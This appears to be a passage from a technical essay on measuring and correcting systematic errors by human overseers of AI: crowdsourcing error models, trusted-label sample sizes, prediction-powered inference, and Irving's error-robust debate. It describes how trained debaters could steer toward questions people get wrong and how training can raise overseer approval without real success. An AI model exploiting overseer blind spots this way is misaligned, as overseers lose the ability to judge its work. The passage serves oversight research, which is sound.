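Zheng and colleagues measured how much known answers improve the methods in their 2017 comparison. They began with a qualification test, in which each of the 85 workers on the company tweets dataset first answered 20 questions with known answers. The other datasets had no test, so the researchers simulated one by randomly drawing 20 of each worker's actual answers. Each method used a worker's test result as its first estimate of that worker's quality, then continued from the votes alone. The table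 shows the percentage of correct labels without the test and with it.

| Method | Product matching | Tweet sentiment | Document relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZC (one accuracy per worker) | 92.80 → 92.95 | 95.10 → 95.10 | 48.21 → 55.24 |
| GLAD | 92.20 → 92.18 | 95.20 → 95.20 | 53.59 → 53.48 |
| Dawid-Skene | 93.66 → 93.98 | 96.00 → 95.90 | 61.30 → 61.42 |
| LFC (Dawid-Skene with priors) | 93.73 → 93.98 | 96.00 → 95.90 | 61.64 → 61.42 |
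| VI-MF (confusion matrices, approximate fit) | 83.91 → 85.26 | 96.00 → 95.90 | – |
| PM (weighted vote) | 89.81 → 90.55 | 95.04 → 95.10 | 59.02 → 59.41 |
| CATD (weighted vote) | 92.66 → 93.11 | 95.50 → 95.50 | 45.32 → 44.09 |

Only ZC on document relevance gained much, and it had started six points below the majority vote. On the adult-content ratings, no score changed by as much as a point. On the emotion ratings, two of the three models that could use the test got worse and the third did not change.

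The gains were small partly because the test results affected only the algorithm's starting point. A better starting point helps when the algorithm would otherwise settle on a poor solution, which is more likely with three labels per product pair than with 20 per tweet. The simulated tests were also more favourable to the methods than real tests would be, because they used the same answers that the methods then analysed, whereas real workers may try harder during a test than afterwards.

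In a second experiment, Zheng and colleagues gave the methods the correct answers to a random share of the items, from none to half, and scored them on the rest. The known answers stayed fixed during fitting, so they contributed to every estimate of a worker's quality. Accuracy generally rose with the share of known answers, but it hardly changed on the tweets, and only a few methods, such as ZC and CATD, were strongly affected. Answering half of the product pairs would take about 4,000 trusted labels, which few projects could afford.

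These results concern average accuracy on tasks where the votes already provided most of the information the methods needed. Known answers help more where the votes alone can't determine the answer, as with the subtly bad group in the example of 1,000 items. If 25 overseers judge each item, a specialist could check ten of the items that received 18 votes for "good". About eight would be bad, which is enough to show which class the group belongs to.

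But the error model must be able to represent that group. One matrix per overseer is not enough, even if the true label of every item is known.

### How many trusted labels it takes

Suppose an overseer passes about 20% of bad programs, and we want to know that rate to within 4 percentage points with 95% confidence. The standard formula gives

*n* = 1.96² × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.04² ≈ 384.

Halving the margin to 2 points would take four times as many. All 384 must be bad programs, which can only be identified by checking. If a tenth of programs are bad, finding 384 by random sampling means checking about 3,840. Choosing weights for a handful of overseers, as in Li and Cai's analysis, can take far fewer trusted labels than estimating each overseer's error rate on each kind of item.

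Rare kinds of item are even harder to check. If a kind makes up 0.5% of the data, a random sample of *n* items has a 0.995<sup>*n*</sup> probability of containing none of them. That probability falls to 5% at about 600 items, but a sample of that size contains only three items of this kind on average. If overseers misjudge 70% of them, it takes about 850 trusted labels to have a 95% chance of including at least one that an overseer got wrong. If the error rate on this kind were 20%, measuring it to within 4 points would take about 77,000 trusted labels.

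It is also hard to tell from a single mistake whether it is random or systematic. If each overseer slips on 10% of ordinary items, checking one overseer against 600 trusted labels will expose about 60 slips, and two systematic errors would be easy to overlook among them. Comparing the trusted labels with a verdict based on many overseers' votes helps, because random slips mostly cancel out and a larger share of the remaining mistakes will be systematic.

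A clean audit therefore only puts a likely upper limit on the error rate. If the learner makes no mistakes on 600 randomly chosen items, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 0.5%. A rate of 0.5% would still mean 5,000 mistakes in a million outputs, and they could all be of one dangerous kind.

Developers can find rare errors with fewer trusted labels by checking the outputs that training would favour, which are those the reward model scores highest. If a kind of flaw appears in 0.5% of all outputs but 20% of the highest-scoring ones, trusted labels on 14 of the highest-scoring outputs give a 95% chance of finding an example.

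### Checking items that everyone agrees on

Overseers who share a mistake will often agree, so using trusted labels only on the doubtful cases where annotators disagree can miss many shared mistakes. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 programs had a flaw that every overseer mistook for sound design. With three overseers, about 438 programs receive three votes for "good", and 73 of these, or 17%, have the flaw, compared with only 10% of the 270 or so programs that split the vote. If twenty of the unanimously approved programs were chosen at random for trusted labels, there would be a 97% chance that at least one had the flaw.

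A project can sample the two groups at different rates, provided that it undoes the difference afterwards. Suppose annotators agree on 80,000 items and disagree on 20,000, and specialists check 300 of each:

| Group | Items | Checked | Mistakes found | Estimated mistakes in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators agree | 80,000 | 300 | 6 (2%) | 1,600 |
| Annotators disagree | 20,000 | 300 | 90 (30%) | 6,000 |

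The estimated error rate is 7,600 out of 100,000, or 7.6%. Simply dividing the 96 mistakes by the 600 items checked would give 16%. Sampling this way also gives a smaller margin of error, 1.6 percentage points compared with 2.1 for 600 items drawn from the whole collection.

Neither group should get too few checks. *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (Liu and Wang, 2019) uses the same kind of weighting to estimate how a whole crowd would vote from a few members' votes, and shows that a single sampling probability near zero can make the estimate extremely variable. If specialists checked only 20 of the 80,000 agreed items, each mistake they found would count as 4,000 mistakes in the estimate.

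### Correcting an estimate made from cheap labels

A small trusted sample can also correct the average of a large number of untrusted labels. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) developed this idea for machine-learning predictions, but it works equally well for labels inferred by an error model. The corrected estimate is the average untrusted label over all *N* items, minus the average amount by which the untrusted labels exceed the trusted ones on the *n* items that have both.

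Suppose an error model classes 80% of 100,000 programs as good. Specialists check 400 at random and find 44 bad programs that it had classed as good and 4 good ones that it had classed as bad. The cheap labels are therefore too favourable by (44 − 4)/400, or 10 points, and the corrected estimate is 70%. Its 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(σ²<sub>cheap − trusted</sub>/*n* + σ²<sub>cheap</sub>/*N*) = 1.96 × √(0.11/400 + 0.16/100,000) ≈ 3.3 points.

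The 400 trusted labels alone would give a margin of error of 4.5 points. Matching the 3.3-point margin obtained with both sets of labels would take about 760 trusted labels if the cheap ones weren't used. Treating the cheap labels as correct would reduce the margin to a quarter of a point, but the estimate itself would be wrong.

If the cheap labels are poor, subtracting them can add more noise than it removes. *PPI++* (2023) therefore multiplies the cheap labels by a weight λ wherever they appear in the formula. A λ of 1 gives the original method, and a λ of 0 ignores the cheap labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even when the cheap labels are biased, and that with a suitable λ it is guaranteed to vary no more than an estimate from the trusted labels alone.

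The correction needs no assumption about how overseers err, so it doesn't matter whether their mistakes are independent. It does depend on how the project obtained its trusted labels:

- They must come from the same population as the cheap ones. If specialists check only short programs, the correction applies only to short programs.
- The error model must not have learned from them, or its mistakes on those items will be unusually rare. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, offer a version for projects that must use one small trusted set for both training and correction.
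- There must be enough of them. When *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) tested two such methods on regressions with five unknowns, they became unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels.
- They must be correct. If the specialists missed a fifth of the bad programs in the example, the corrected estimate would converge on 76% instead of 70%.

*Surrogate Representation Inference for Noisy Text and Image Annotations* (Nakamura, 2025) confirmed the last point in simulations, where errors in the human labels caused substantial bias and made the confidence intervals unreliable. Nakamura's remedy uses several people's labels for each text, but it assumes that their errors don't depend on the true label or the text's content. Systematic errors break that assumption, but the paper provides a way to test it with a small number of carefully made labels.

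*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a correction measured on one model may not suit another. If overseers overrate model A's programs by 10 points and model B's by 20, using A's correction for both would leave B's score 10 points too high. Similarly, a correction measured on a model before training may not suit it afterwards.

The method also corrects only an average. It can show that 10% too many programs passed, but not which ones, so it can't repair a training set. Anyone who corrects for a suspected cause of the errors has to check that the suspicion is right. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tried to remove AI judges' preference for length when picking the best candidates. In one set of summaries, people gave longer ones higher quality scores, and the correction lowered the share of top candidates recovered from 0.52 to 0.43. The correction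 helped on another dataset, where the human reference answers didn't favour length.

### When nobody can supply the answer

In the cases discussed so far, someone could find the right answer with more resources. That may not be possible for work beyond the overseers' ability, in which case the trusted labels have to come from another source.

Researchers can get trusted answers to a sample of questions by spending far more time and expertise on them than overseers normally have. This measures the mistakes that extra effort removes, but not those that remain. Researchers can also choose questions that experts can answer, and have non-experts supervise a model that knows more than they do. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) describes this approach, known as sandwiching. Applying the measured error rates to questions that experts can't answer either is a guess.

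Another option is to use tasks whose outcome becomes known later, such as making a forecast or writing a program that may crash when run. UK AISI notes that an output's consequences may be clearly good or bad even when a judge can't tell in advance. But the answers come late, and some flaws, such as a security hole that nobody has exploited, have no visible effect.

Developers can also plant flaws in sound programs and count how many the overseers find. But this only tests overseers on flaws that somebody thought of, and *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* predicts that AI agents will make errors that don't resemble human mistakes.

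### Assuming only that errors are few

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), by Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute, proposes a weaker assumption. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions and that nobody knows which, rather than modelling where they go wrong. A conclusion is then accepted only if it would hold under any set of errors within that limit.

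Irving applied this to debate, a proposed form of oversight in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. One system, Alice, defends a claim, and the other, Bob, attacks it. Bob may mark up to a fraction ε of the questions as ones that people get wrong and replace the human answers to them with any others. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when some argument for her claim is robust to that many errors.

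*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) uses an example to show which arguments are robust. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. If 66 do, the conclusion survives mistakes about any 16 of them. If only 50 do, one mistake can overturn it. Under the paper's debate rules, one debater, Bob, can win by showing that the other debater, Alice, has made an argument that is too sensitive to such mistakes.

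Robust arguments also take less work to check. If Alice says that two-thirds of the papers support a false claim, she must be wrong about at least a quarter of the papers she counts as supporting it. Bob has a 94% chance of finding one of these errors if he checks ten of those papers at random. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) reaches a similar result with a single AI system and no opponent. If changing a fraction ε of the human answers can't alter the conclusion, a checker needs to verify only about 1/ε answers, ignoring slowly growing factors.

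Chen and colleagues suggest making more tasks robust by rephrasing questions, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. That works for random errors but would not correct a shared misconception. Spot checks confirm only that the AI system reported the human answers accurately, not that those answers were right.

The meaning of ε depends on which questions it covers. Irving distinguishes the questions people normally receive from those trained debaters choose to ask them. Suppose people are wrong on 1% of ordinary questions. If debaters learn to draw a tenth of their questions from that 1%, people will be wrong on about 10% of the questions in the debate, and if debaters draw all their questions from it, people will be wrong on every one. Developers can observe which questions trained debaters ask, but they are still assuming that people's error rate on those questions is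 low.

Bob's list of marked questions would also be too long to write down. Irving suggested storing a copy of Bob from before the debate and asking it about each question separately. Random questions would be used to test that the copy doesn't mark too many. The copy would have to plan for a great many questions in advance, and Irving had no solution to that.

In a comment on the post, Wei Dai objected that no experiment can measure ε if many of the questions have no known answers. Dai also doubted that many arguments could survive even a small ε. If an infallible test of whether any computer program will eventually stop replaced the human judge, Bob could mark every question relevant to the program under debate, since these would be a tiny fraction of questions about all possible programs. Alice would then have nothing to cite.

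Irving gave two replies to the first objection. Developers could roughly estimate ε by comparing ordinary answers with answers produced using more people, expertise and time. This works only for questions where the extra resources make answers more accurate, and it is hard to know which questions those are. For example, if a panel of experts rechecked 600 random questions and overturned none of the answers, ε would probably be below 0.5%, assuming the panel was right. Developers could also raise ε until the system stopped making useful progress, then lower it slightly. Irving conceded that this option "isn't amazing". It finds the largest error rate a useful system can tolerate, which may be smaller than the overseers' actual error rate. Neither reply addresses Dai's example about computer programs.

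Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, instead wanted a richer theory of human error that covers tiredness, skill and manipulation. The two approaches can work together. Irving expects other methods to handle errors whose location is known, and an error model could be one of those methods. The bound would then have to cover only the errors that the model misses.

### Results that should rule out relying on an error model

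Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, recommend that reports on AI judges include separate results for different parts of the data, tests for known biases and estimates of how far judges' errors depend on one another. Developers need the same information about human overseers. They should not rely on an error model if they find any of the following:

- Two versions of the model predict hidden votes about equally well but infer different true labels for many items.
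- The model assumes independence, but different groups of three annotators give clearly contradictory estimates of the same person's accuracy.
- On a random trusted sample, the inferred labels are no more accurate than the majority vote.
- The model is overconfident. Of 100 trusted items that it rates as 99% certain, about one should be wrong. Five or more would be wrong by chance only about once in 300 such samples.
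- Specialists find more mistakes than the model predicts among items on which all the annotators agreed.
- The remaining mistakes have something in common, such as the same kind of security hole, even if they are few.
- Overseers' error rates on the learner's latest outputs differ from the rates in the model.
- Overseers' approval rises during training, but the success rate on trusted labels doesn't.
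- Specialists working separately often disagree about what the trusted labels should be.
- All the trusted labels come from questions that are easier than the ones the learner will face.
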